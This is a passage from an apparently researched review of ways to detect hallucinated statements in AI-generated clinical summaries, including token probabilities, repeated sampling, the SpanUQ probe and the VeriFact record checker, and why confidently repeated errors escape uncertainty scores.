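| Mild knee arthritis (true, minor) | 3 / 0 / 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Rheumatology appointment (invented) | 0 / 0 / 10 | 1.00 | no score | 0 |

None of the rules handles all three claims well. If missing mentions count against a claim, the arthritis looks more doubtful than the wrong dose. Ignoring missing mentions puts those two in the right order but gives the invented appointment no score. The entropy rule measures how much the versions differ from one another, not how far they differ from the summary. It therefore rates the appointment as completely certain, because all ten versions fall into one group. A claim that all ten versions contradicted would also score 0.

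RadFlag's rule for omissions suits radiology reports, because radiologists usually list every abnormality they see and often leave normal findings unsaid. A version that doesn't mention a pneumonia counts against a sentence reporting one, while a version that doesn't mention the bones supports "no fracture". This second part of the rule makes false reassurance hard to catch, because "no fracture" loses support only when other versions report a fracture. Discharge summaries have no such general convention. A fixed template would help, because if every version has to fill in a medication list, a missing drug is more informative than it would be in free text.

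When Farquhar and colleagues regenerated sentences in a biography, one version would describe the person's family and the next their profession, so the model looked uncertain about facts when it was only uncertain about what to mention next. They avoided most of this problem by asking direct questions. They split the biography into claims, had a model write questions to which each claim would be the answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They then calculated semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this separated true from false claims better than two methods that relied on the model's own judgement of whether a claim was true.

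For the furosemide dose, the question could be "What dose of furosemide should the patient take?" If all three new answers are 20 mg and the summary has 40 mg, the entropy is 0.56. It is also 0.56 if the summary is right and one of the new answers is wrong, so a system that flags claims would do better to check whether the summary's version differs from most of the new answers. The wording of the questions also matters, because "When is the rheumatology appointment?" assumes that there is one, and the model might invent it again.

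### What resampling costs

Generating ten extra versions takes about ten times the text generation, and the software must then compare them. For a 27-sentence visit note, checking each sentence against each version separately takes 270 comparisons. RadFlag reduces this to one request per sentence by giving GPT-4 all ten reports at once. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* describes checking each sentence against each whole report as too slow for routine use. Its sentence score instead compares structured findings that software extracts from the reports.

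Fewer samples may be enough. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of versions from 20 to 4, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. But with four versions a claim can have only five levels of support, so a developer has few thresholds to choose from. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method that estimates semantic entropy with less computation.

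Checking a model's claims against repeated samples is inexpensive. To build their training data, Zhang and colleagues generated 21 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, which took about 40 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips, or roughly seven seconds per prompt. They paid about $1,000, or five cents per prompt, for Claude Opus 4.6 to split the responses into claims and check these against the samples. A clinical summary would cost more, because the responses averaged only 173 words and a model summarizing a hospital stay has far more to read. Even at ten times the price, it would be cheap compared with several minutes of a clinician's time. Delay may be a bigger obstacle for AI scribes, whose users want the note straight after the visit, although the model can generate the samples in parallel.

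### Estimating disagreement from a single run

Several groups have tried to get the benefit of repeated sampling without generating the extra text. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compares the average and highest token entropy of a single answer with a reference distribution, then combines the two. On eight question-answering benchmarks, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample repeatedly. In other tests, however, token entropy has done worse on summaries than on question answering.

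Another approach, used in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), trains a simple classifier, or probe, to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. As *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains, the developer first samples several answers to each training question, calculates their semantic entropy and labels it high or low. A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the hidden states of a single run. In use, its predicted probability of "high" replaces the entropy, so no resampling is needed.

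A probe of this kind rates a whole answer, while SpanUQ, built by Zhang and colleagues, also finds the individual claims within it. SpanUQ is a network of about 25 million parameters attached to a language model, which stays unchanged. For Qwen3-14B, it reads the hidden states from three of the model's 40 layers, in the middle-to-late region where the signal was strongest in the researchers' tests. Each of its 32 slots can propose one claim, giving its start and end, the probability that it is a real claim, and an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The slots compare their proposals with each other, which helps to avoid duplicates. Claims may overlap, since one word can belong to two of them. The network then makes a second pass with its first estimates as extra input and discards the unused slots.

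All this adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to write the answer. The test answers averaged about 15 claims, so 32 slots were plenty. A 27-sentence visit note could easily contain more than 32 claims, so a clinical version would probably need more slots.

The training labels come from sampling. For each prompt, the model wrote one main response and 20 others at a higher temperature. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main response into claims and decided, for every claim and every sample, whether the sample supported it, contradicted it or did not mention it. The label is the number of contradictions divided by the number of samples that took a position:

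u = contradictions ÷ (supports + contradictions)

If 6 samples support a claim, 2 contradict it and 12 do not mention it, the label is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Zhang and colleagues dropped about 18,000 of 311,000 claims that had no label because no sample supported or contradicted them. In a clinical summary, an invented appointment that appears in only one version would fall into this group, so a detector trained this way might be trained on few such errors.

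Against these labels, with 0.5 as the dividing line, SpanUQ had an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.944 for five language models in a single training run per model. The averages over five runs were slightly lower, at 0.884 to 0.930. Both ranges measure how well the detector predicts what resampling would have found, not how well it identifies wrong claims. To check whether claims were wrong, five annotators each judged 400 claims from Qwen3-14B, 2,000 in total, and had to cite an outside source for every judgement.

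The labels tracked errors. Among claims with a label below 0.2, 5.8% were wrong, and the share rose steadily to 87.6% among claims with a label of 0.8 or more. Flagging the 291 claims with a label of at least 0.5 would have caught about 61% of the wrong claims, and 77.7% of the flagged claims would have been wrong, compared with 8.6% of the rest. SpanUQ's own flags caught 55% of the wrong claims, and 51% of the claims they marked were wrong, so its single run saves time but is less accurate.

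Zhang and colleagues nonetheless report that SpanUQ beats every sampling method they compared it with, including SelfCheckGPT, which had an AUROC of 0.808 for Qwen3-14B. But the sampling methods gave each response a single score and applied it to every claim, so they could not pick out one wrong claim in a mostly correct answer. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of scoring claims separately than about the value of sampling.

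The labels measure only whether the model contradicts itself. About a fifth of the claims with a label of 0.5 or more were correct. The researchers examined 45 of these and found that the samples did contradict each other in 40 cases, so the model had been uncertain but happened to be right. An error that the model repeats in every sample gets a low label, as it would with any method based on consistency.

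A developer adapting SpanUQ to clinical summaries would have to generate new labels from summaries of real records and train a detector for each language model, which takes three to nine hours on one graphics chip. Resampling can still be used with commercial services that do not provide the model's hidden states.

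## Can a separate checker score each statement against the record?

Token probabilities and repeated sampling both estimate the language model's uncertainty when it wrote a statement. A separate checker, or verifier, compares the statement with the patient's record and rates how well the record supports it. The checker's rating can disagree with the uncertainty estimates in either direction. A model may misread a dose and repeat the mistake in all ten samples, giving a semantic entropy of 0, but a checker that finds "furosemide 20 mg daily" in the medication list should still rate "40 mg" as unsupported. A model may also split its probability between "continue" and "take", though a checker will accept either verb.

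A checker needs only the summary and the record, so it works with any summarizer and on text a doctor has edited. It can show the clinician the passage that conflicts with the statement, which a flag based on the model's uncertainty cannot do.

### From a statement to a score

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe a checker they built at Stanford from openly available models. It covers the first three of the four steps below, and the fourth comes from Bedi and colleagues' system.

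1. **Split the summary into claims.** Llama 3.1 70B rewrites the summary as simple sentences, each stating one thing about the patient.
2. **Search the record.** The software has already split the patient's notes into facts in the same way. For each claim it looks for facts with a similar meaning and facts that share the same words, and another model sorts the results by relevance. Up to 50 facts go on to the next step, along with details such as the type of note they came from.
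3. **Rate the support.** Llama compares the claim with these facts. It labels the claim "supported", "not supported" (the record contradicts it or backs only part of it) or "not addressed" (the record doesn't mention it), and gives a reason.
4. **Turn the ratings into a score.** The software repeats the rating and averages the results, which gives a number to compare with a threshold.

VeriFact split one summary, about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, into 30 claims and rated 27 as supported. According to the summary, he was intubated because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nurses' notes, it was for a procedure, so VeriFact rated that claim "not supported". The summary also listed vomiting among his symptoms, but the record did not mention it, so VeriFact rated that claim "not addressed". An interface could display these reasons next to the flags.

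Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. But splitting can also create errors. One summary listed several tests and then said they had found no sign of heart or lung disease or of an infection around the eye. Llama turned part of this into the claim that a heart ultrasound had ruled out the eye infection, which makes no medical sense.

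Bedi and colleagues' system scores each sentence by averaging five ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 from a judge, GPT-5-mini, which gives eleven possible scores from 0 to 1. But the judge gave the same rating all five times for 63–90% of sentences, depending on the task. Those sentences all score exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, and a threshold cannot separate sentences with the same score. Agreement among the five ratings also shows only that the judge is consistent, since a wrong statement scores 1 if the judge misreads the record as supporting it all five times.

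### How VeriFact compared with clinicians

Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. For each patient they used two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by a doctor and one by Llama from the notes. They split both into sentences and into single claims, about 13,000 statements in total. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label.

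| Text | Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Llama | Single claims | 89% | 89% |
| Written by Llama | Sentences | 85% | 93% |
| Written by doctors | Single claims | 73% | 65% |
| Written by doctors | Sentences | 67% | 67% |

These are the results of VeriFact's best set-ups. Chung and colleagues take them as a sign that VeriFact may check facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact because a majority label is less erratic than one clinician's, and so easier to agree with. Most statements in Llama's summaries were also supported, so a checker that always answered "supported" would have agreed with the clinicians on most of them.

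Flags depend on how well the checker handles the remaining statements, and clinicians often disagreed about these. When at least one of the three clinicians had labelled a claim in Llama's summaries "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. That is about the rate to expect if most of these claims split the group two to one, because only one of the three pairs agrees in such a split. Flag recall and precision measured against these labels will be uncertain however good the checker is.

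VeriFact did worse on the doctors' text partly because the doctors knew things not in the intensive-care notes. It also often chose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". When Chung and colleagues merged these two labels, agreement on the doctors' text rose to about 79%. A system that only decides whether to show a flag can merge the labels, but the distinction is useful to the reader because a "not supported" statement probably needs correcting, while a "not addressed" one may be an invention or something new the doctor wants to add.

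*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) contains the final labels and verdicts from several newer open models, so other developers can test a checker against the same clinicians' labels.

Bedi and colleagues tested their flags against clinicians' labels on 46 documents. The flags covered 73 of the 83 sentences that the clinicians had marked as unsupported, a recall of 88%. This figure may be a little optimistic, because most of these documents were also used to set the threshold.

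### Entailment classifiers and language-model judges

The support rating can also come from an entailment classifier, a much smaller model trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It returns probabilities, so one pass gives a graded score, and a hospital can run it on its own computers. Small classifiers usually accept only a few hundred words at a time, so a search step first has to find the relevant passages in a long record.

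Williams used one of these classifiers to compare the sentences in summaries of clinical trials with each trial's registry entry. The average probability that the entry supported a sentence was 0.16 for GPT-4o's summaries, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Flagging every sentence that scored below 0.5 would therefore have marked at least about two thirds of the sentences by GPT-4o and Claude. In the 51 summaries that an annotator scored by hand, the classifier's average for a summary did not correlate with the annotator's score for unsupported claims (r = −0.06).

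Williams's explanation is that a plausible invented sentence can get a normal score because it contradicts nothing in the source. But a classifier that worked as intended would put such a sentence in the "neither" category. The weak result may come from this particular classifier, or from averaging over a whole summary, which hides a single bad sentence. With only 51 summaries, the study could also have missed a modest correlation.

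Language-model judges seem to be better than entailment classifiers. In Bedi and colleagues' tests, an entailment classifier had to flag 1.6 to 6.4 times as many sentences as GPT-5-mini to meet the same limit on missed errors.

Part of a language-model judge's advantage may come from handling paraphrase. It can combine facts from several notes and accept a conclusion that none of them states word for word. Its instructions also set how much inference to allow, and that choice made a large difference to the measured hallucination rate in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. An entailment classifier's strictness comes from its training data, so a developer cannot change it by rewording an instruction.

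Dates are harder to check because a statement can be true of one day and false of another. If a patient received heparin on the first day and stopped on the third, the early notes can seem to support "discharged on heparin." Chung and colleagues gave the judge the retrieved facts either in order of relevance or in date order with timestamps, and concluded that this made little difference to its judgments. That was true for whole sentences, but for single claims, when the judge had 50 facts from the whole record, agreement on whether a claim was supported was 89.3% with dates and 86.6% without.

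A database query may suit some statements better than a judge. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) turns claims such as "The patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours" into queries on the structured part of the record. It also uses medical reference data, so a claim that the patient received a vasodilator matches an entry for nitroprusside.

Negation causes two problems. "Denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain" are similar enough that a similarity search will return both, and the judge then has to tell them apart by one word. Many negative statements also have no supporting passage in the record. If a patient does not have diabetes, the notes may never mention it, and a strict checker would rate "no history of diabetes" as "not addressed". The main results of these studies pool all statements, so they do not show how often either kind of checker gets negation wrong.

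### When the search misses a passage

A judge can only use the facts that the search returns. If the search misses the note that mentions a rheumatology referral, a true statement about the referral looks invented and gets a flag. How many facts the search returned affected VeriFact's agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. The table gives agreement on whether a statement in Llama's summaries was supported, using the same search method and date format throughout:

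| Facts retrieved per statement | Sentences | Single claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 78.2% |
| 25 | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 89.3% |

Most of these statements were supported, so the extra disagreements with five facts must mostly be true statements that VeriFact rated as unsupported. Agreement on single claims was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Searching only the current hospital stay lowered agreement on single claims from 89.3% to 84.1%, even though Llama had written the summaries from that stay's notes alone.

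True statements far outnumber errors, so a search that misses the support for even a small share of them adds many false flags. In a 27-sentence visit note with one unsupported sentence, a search that fails for 5% of the 26 true sentences adds 1.3 false flags on average, which alone would keep flag precision below 50%.

Short sources avoid this problem because the judge can read them in full. In Bedi and colleagues' data, the findings section of a chest X-ray report averages 8 sentences, a visit transcript averages 52, and the discharge records from their own hospital system average 359. A patient with many admissions has far more. For long records, the interface could show the retrieved passages beside each flag, so a clinician who remembers the rheumatology note would see that it is missing.

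### When the judge shares the summarizer's mistakes

VeriFact used the same Llama model to write the summaries, split them into claims and rate the claims. Chung and colleagues gave the model different instructions for each task, but its knowledge and the way it interprets notes stay the same. If a cardiologist writes "MS" for mitral stenosis, the model may read it as multiple sclerosis and put that diagnosis in the summary. When it checks the summary against the same note, it may repeat the mistake and rate the diagnosis as supported, so the clinician would see no flag.

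A judge from a different developer than the summarizing model is less likely to make the same mistake. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check summaries by Llama, but GPT-5 supplied the labels they used to set the threshold and measure the results. If both GPT models miss the same error, the test counts the unflagged sentence as correct.

The researchers simulated this by adding labelling errors that matched the judge's own mistakes. They aimed for at most 15% of documents to contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. The figure was about 12–13% for all three document types before they added the errors. It then rose to 16–17% for visit notes and hospital-stay summaries and to 27% for their hospital's discharge summaries. In another test they had GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini write the summaries too, and the figure stayed under 15% after they reset the threshold. But GPT-5 still supplied the labels,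 so this test could not detect a mistake that the writer, judge and labeller all shared.

Using several models from different developers as judges should help. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, tested a "jury" of ten language models that decides by majority vote. For each of 30 patients from Stanford's general medical wards, senior physicians picked three key facts from the original discharge summary, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. The jury then decided whether AI-written summaries of the same stays included each of the 90 facts. Seven physicians did the same, and their majority vote was the reference.

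Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92), compared with an average of 0.67 for one physician against the other six. For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above the physician average. The jury scored higher than most of its members. A cheaper jury of three models also met the study's standard of being not much worse than one physician.

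MedFactEval starts from a list of facts and looks for them in the summary, whereas a flagging system starts from the summary's own statements. MedFactEval would therefore miss an invented appointment that is not on the list. A second vote, on whether the summary contradicts a key fact, comes closer to flagging. In one case the jury found that a summary described a switch from one blood thinner to another as a new prescription, which hid the earlier treatment. But Grolleau and colleagues' agreement figures cover only whether a fact was present, so it is unclear how often physicians would agree with the contradiction votes.

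A flagging system could use the same jury of models to rate each statement against the record, and the statement's score would be the share of votes for "supported". A split vote would show disagreement between models about what the record supports, which five ratings from one model could not show.

### When the record is wrong

A high verifier score means that the record contains the statement, but the record may be wrong. VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true. Chung and colleagues point out that records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text pasted from earlier notes, and that an error can stay in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. If a summary repeats such an error, the verifier scores the statement as fully supported and does not flag it.

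If a doctor corrects a mistaken penicillin allergy in the summary, the checker may flag the correction because the older notes all mention the allergy. It can also flag things the doctor learned at the bedside that nobody had written down. Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact's agreement with clinicians on single claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% when doctors add such details to a draft. If a patient is new to the hospital and has no records from elsewhere, the checker would mark much of a correct summary as "not addressed".

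## Which errors do uncertainty scores miss?

Token probabilities can flag statements that the model writes with low probability, and repeated sampling can flag statements that change from one sample to the next. Both miss confidently wrong statements, which the model writes with high probability and repeats when sampled again. Other papers use different names for these errors. For example, *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls them "stubborn hallucinations".

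Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorted errors by the probability the model gave them and by whether the model repeated them, then worked out which method could catch each kind. If a model gives a different wrong answer every time, each with high probability, sampling can catch the error but token probabilities cannot. If it gives the same wrong answer every time with low probability, only token probabilities can help. If it gives the same wrong answer every time with high probability, only a separate checker from a different provider can help.

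### Why a wrong statement can get a high probability

A token's probability measures how predictable it is in context, not whether it is true. When Chauhan asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash about the occupations of obscure people, the models sometimes gave the most common kind of answer, such as "politician", and repeated it in every sample.

An error is more likely to repeat across samples when the model gives it a higher probability. Suppose one token decides a fact and the model gives the wrong option a probability of 0.55. The chance that ten samples all contain the error is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.3%. With a probability of 0.95 the chance is 60%, and with 0.99 it is 90%. If one sample in ten differs, the semantic entropy is still only 0.33, compared with 0.90 for the disputed furosemide dose.

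Instruction training makes confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 22,267 trivia questions, before and after this training. They counted the wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The untrained versions gave 38 to 104 such answers and the trained versions gave 560 to 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. Before training, 3–4% of all answers at or above that probability were wrong. After training, 11–26% were wrong, by calculation from the same counts.

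Huang and colleagues traced the change through the stages of training. Training on example answers narrowed the model's range of candidates. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people rate higher, then widened the gap between the top candidate and the rest. The usual training formula keeps rewarding a wider gap even if nothing supports the favoured answer. Capping the gap cut confident errors by up to 35%, while five methods applied after training, including resampling and an entropy threshold, removed at most about 8%.

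These models answered from memory, whereas a model that summarizes a record has the correct information in front of it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation by using only questions that a model had answered correctly several times. When the same questions were asked in a different setting, such as after a child's request for help with a school project, the model got some of them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers fell on the confident side of the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether confidence was measured by token probability, the gap between the two likeliest tokens or semantic entropy. So a model can be confidently wrong even when it is able to produce the right answer.

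### How common these errors are

The measured share depends heavily on the definition:

| Study | Which errors count as confident | Share of all errors studied |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Average token probability of at least 0.95 | 5–16% |
| Simhi and colleagues | Certainty above the best cut-off | 10–40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fewer than a fifth of the samples that took a position contradicted the claim | 24% |
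| Darshan and colleagues | Same wrong answer in at least two of three samples | 59–77% for three models, 16–30% for a fourth |

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures for missed errors. These are probably inflated, because the study left out questions that the model got right in one sample and wrong in another, and sampling is best at detecting errors on those questions.

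The 24% figure, calculated from the results of Zhang and colleagues, who built the SpanUQ detector, is the most relevant to flagging because people judged individual claims in longer answers. Of roughly 370 wrong claims, about 90 had a label below 0.2, meaning that the samples hardly ever contradicted them. Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to the model generating the same incorrect claim in all its samples. Some of the low labels may be based on less evidence, because the formula ignores samples that do not mention the claim. For example, a claim gets a label of 0 if one sample supports it and the other 19 do not mention it.

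Sampling is close to useless for detecting errors that the model always repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as repeated if 15 extra samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. Semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. Average token probability did a little better on the repeated errors, at 0.46 to 0.63. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 before instruction training to 0.51 after it. But *The First Token Knows* reports 0.793 for instruction-tuned models of similar size, so the result may not hold for other models or questions.

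The share of errors that uncertainty scores miss may also be growing. Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adds that models increasingly decline to answer when unsure, so the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. Chauhan's results also fit this trend, since the best detectors of each type had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on trivia questions for Llama-3-8B but only 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If clinical summaries follow this pattern, a better model will make fewer errors, but uncertainty scores will catch a smaller share of them.

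A second model can catch many of the errors that a model repeats every time. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B always repeated its mistake. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer into another model and trained a small classifier on that model's internal activations. Combining this classifier with one trained on the first model's own activations raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when they trained on one set of questions and tested on another.

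However, a second model does not help if it is missing the same information. On 500 questions that have no answer, the three models in Chauhan's study answered confidently 88–93% of the time. Every detector did about as well as chance, including one that used a fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge. The judges had no source text. A checker with the patient's record should do better because it can detect statements that are missing from the record.

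### Causes of confident errors in clinical summaries

The table sorts confident errors in summaries by cause, with invented examples. The last three columns are predictions based on how the methods work, because none of these studies compared all three on clinical errors.

| Cause | Record | Summary | Would token probabilities catch it? | Would sampling? | Would a checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
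| Common pattern overrides the record | Rash after penicillin | "No known drug allergies" | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |
| Wrong side or vessel | Clot in a left artery | "Right" | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Old medication carried forward | Warfarin stopped in March | "Takes warfarin" | Rarely | Sometimes | If it finds the March note |
| Relative's history given to the patient | Mother had breast cancer | "History of breast cancer" | Rarely | Sometimes | If the passage still mentions the mother |
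| Plan reported as done | "Consider CT if pain persists" | "CT performed" | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
| Error already in the chart | "Type 1 diabetes", but the patient has type 2 | "Type 1 diabetes" | No | No | No |

Stock phrases are the clearest case of a model following a common pattern instead of the record. Once a model has written "No known", the probability of "drug allergies" coming next is near 1, whatever the patient's history. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of clot removal from brain arteries. One patient had a small bleed during the procedure that stopped by itself, but the models' summaries all omitted it and stated that there had been no complication. The models came from different developers, but the researchers had fine-tuned all of them on the same 1,900 reports. A second model trained on the same hospital's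 reports may therefore make the same error, unlike the unrelated models in Tan and colleagues' test.

The same study found 114 hallucinations in 400 summaries by four models. Of these, 51 (44.74%) gave the wrong side of the body and another 35 (30.70%) named the wrong vessel. Six summaries had both errors. One model described two arteries that the report never mentioned. The researchers suggest that reports repeat "left", "right" and vessel names so often that models combine them wrongly, especially as many labels for vessel segments, such as M1, A1 and P2, are similar. They did not measure the models' confidence, so it is unknown how many of the wrong-side errors uncertainty scores would have flagged.

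Token entropy is poor at catching left/right errors, even when the model is unsure of the side. With two candidates, entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so a near-even split between "left" and "right" scores lower than the harmless choice among four verbs in the furosemide example, which had an entropy of 1.28. Sampling handles this better, since about half the samples would contradict the summary. It would still miss a side that the model copied from a sentence about a different vessel, because the model could repeat the mistake in every sample.

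When a summary lists a medication the patient has stopped, that is usually a copying error too. The words "warfarin 5 mg daily" may appear in twenty old notes and the decision to stop in only one, so most of the passages a model could copy are out of date. Copying tends to make a model's probabilities sharper, so the wrong line can look as certain as a correct one. Sampling would show disagreement if some samples picked up the later note. A checker's search may also return the twenty old notes and miss the one recording the decision to stop. In a hospital trial of cancer-patient summaries, Ahmad and colleagues found that clinicians gave some of their lowest ratings, 2.5 to 3 out of 5, to summaries that seemed out of date and did not make clear what period the data covered.

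A line about a relative's illness under the heading "Family history" may contain only "breast cancer at 52". A checker that splits notes into separate facts can lose the heading, and the line then seems to support the false statement that the patient had breast cancer. A developer could fix this by keeping the section heading with each fact.

A summary can confuse what has happened with what is only planned by getting a small word wrong, such as "consider", "if" or "scheduled". "CT performed" is common wording, so it is likely to have a high probability even when the CT was only planned. There is some evidence that a checker can catch these errors. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, a summary listed a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when the patient had already attended it, and the AI judge, a Mistral model, marked the summary down. But the judge also marked down a summary for giving an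 assessment date as "Nov 21st" when the data had "Nov 21st, 2025", which looks like a false alarm.

No uncertainty score can detect an error that is repeated throughout the chart. Sampling may help if a newer note contains the correction, because some samples might follow the old note and others the new one. Missing data causes a similar problem. Clinicians in Ahmad and colleagues' study reported what looked like dosing errors, but the AI model had never received the medication information they expected to see. A checker working from the same data could not have noticed. Catching either kind of error depends on a clinician or patient who knows the correct information.

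### Are the missed errors the more harmful ones?

None of these studies settles whether uncertainty scores miss harmful errors, because none recorded both an uncertainty score and a harm rating for the same clinical errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the share of hallucinations that were serious, but not whether the model was confident about them.

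The errors that uncertainty scores miss could be worse than the ones they catch. Common patterns tend to erase exceptions, such as an allergy or a complication, and exceptions are often what should change a patient's care. The thrombectomy researchers warn that errors in summaries could lead to a procedure at the wrong site. A statement that is highly predictable to a model may also look unremarkable to a clinician, who would then have less reason to question it.

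Uncertainty scores can miss errors that a model repeats across samples, but many of these are probably trivial, such as a made-up routine instruction to see the family doctor. Some of the most dangerous errors do show uncertainty, such as a dose that changes from sample to sample. The harm from missed errors probably depends on the type of document, because confusing left and right matters more in a report on a stroke procedure than in a note about a cold.

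How much protection flags give depends on how harmful the missed errors are. If flags caught 60% of errors and the missed ones were on average twice as harmful as the caught ones, the flags would cover 43% of the total potential harm (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 2)). If the missed errors were half as harmful as the caught ones, the figure would be 75%.

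## Does a flag mean the model is unsure or the doctors were?

A radiologist who writes "possible pulmonary embolism" suspects a blood clot in the lungs but could not confirm it from the scan. Doubt recorded by clinicians, like this, is clinical uncertainty, and a good summary repeats it because the next clinician's decisions depend on it. Model uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about what to write, and it shows in the token probabilities or in differences between samples. Either can occur without the other. A model may copy "possible" with a probability of 0.99, or split its probability among several wordings of a diagnosis that the doctors had confirmed.

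A clinician who sees a flag on "possible pulmonary embolism" may think it means only that the diagnosis is uncertain, which they already know, and move on. They would do the same if a later scan had ruled out the clot and the summary was wrong.

### Four versions of one diagnosis

The record can state the diagnosis with or without doubt, and the summary can keep or change that level of certainty. The last two columns are predictions based on how the methods work.

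| Record | Summary | Result | Would token probabilities or sampling flag it? | Would a checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible pulmonary embolism" | "Possible pulmonary embolism" | Faithful | Sometimes | Rarely |
| "Possible pulmonary embolism" | "Pulmonary embolism" | False certainty | Often not | If it compares degrees of certainty |
| "Pulmonary embolism" | "Pulmonary embolism" | Faithful | Rarely | Rarely |
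| "Pulmonary embolism" | "Possible pulmonary embolism" | False doubt | Sometimes | Often not |

For the first row, suppose the model could open the line with "Possible" (probability 0.40), "Suspected" (0.35) or "Concern for" (0.25). All three are faithful, but "Possible" has the same surprisal as the harmless verb in the furosemide example, so it could also be falsely flagged.

These false flags could outnumber the unsupported sentences in a note. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which about 15% of the findings (2,066 of 14,049) were tentative. If the same share of sentences were hedged in a 27-sentence visit note, it would have about four hedged sentences. Flagging half of them would add two false flags, while a typical note has only one unsupported sentence.

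For the second row, suppose the model tends to drop the hedge and writes "Pulmonary" as the first word with a probability of 0.90. Its surprisal is only 0.11, so the false certainty gets no flag. Sampling can even score the faithful wording as more doubtful than the false one. If nine of ten further versions leave out "possible", a method that counts disagreements gives the false "pulmonary embolism" a score of 1 out of 10 and a faithful "possible pulmonary embolism" 9 out of 10. If the software treats the two wordings as equivalent, it flags neither.

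A checker has a better chance of catching false certainty. A judge that can rate a claim "partly supported", like the one Bedi and colleagues used, could give "pulmonary embolism" 0.5 each time, which is below a threshold of 0.6. But a judge told to allow reasonable inferences might accept the diagnosis, especially if the patient received blood thinners. False doubt is harder for a checker to catch, because a record that states a diagnosis outright also seems to support calling it possible.

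### How often models drop the doctors' doubt

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a benchmark to measure this. It has 1,200 documents, 200 each of six kinds: three sections of hospital discharge summaries, two sections of radiology reports, and whole pathology reports. A program searched them for phrases on a fixed list and paired each phrase with the finding it applied to. Du and colleagues chose fixed rules because a language model would have been labelling a test for other language models. The program found 9,184 pairs at five levels:

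| Level | Typical phrases | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Not asserted, only under investigation | "rule out", "evaluate for" | 706 |

Three models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then each turned every document into a short handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Du and colleagues first counted how many of the findings still appeared in the output. Among those retained, they measured how often the level of certainty stayed the same and how often the hedge vanished, leaving a definite statement. They also counted smaller shifts towards certainty (4–6% of retained findings) and shifts towards doubt (1–2%).

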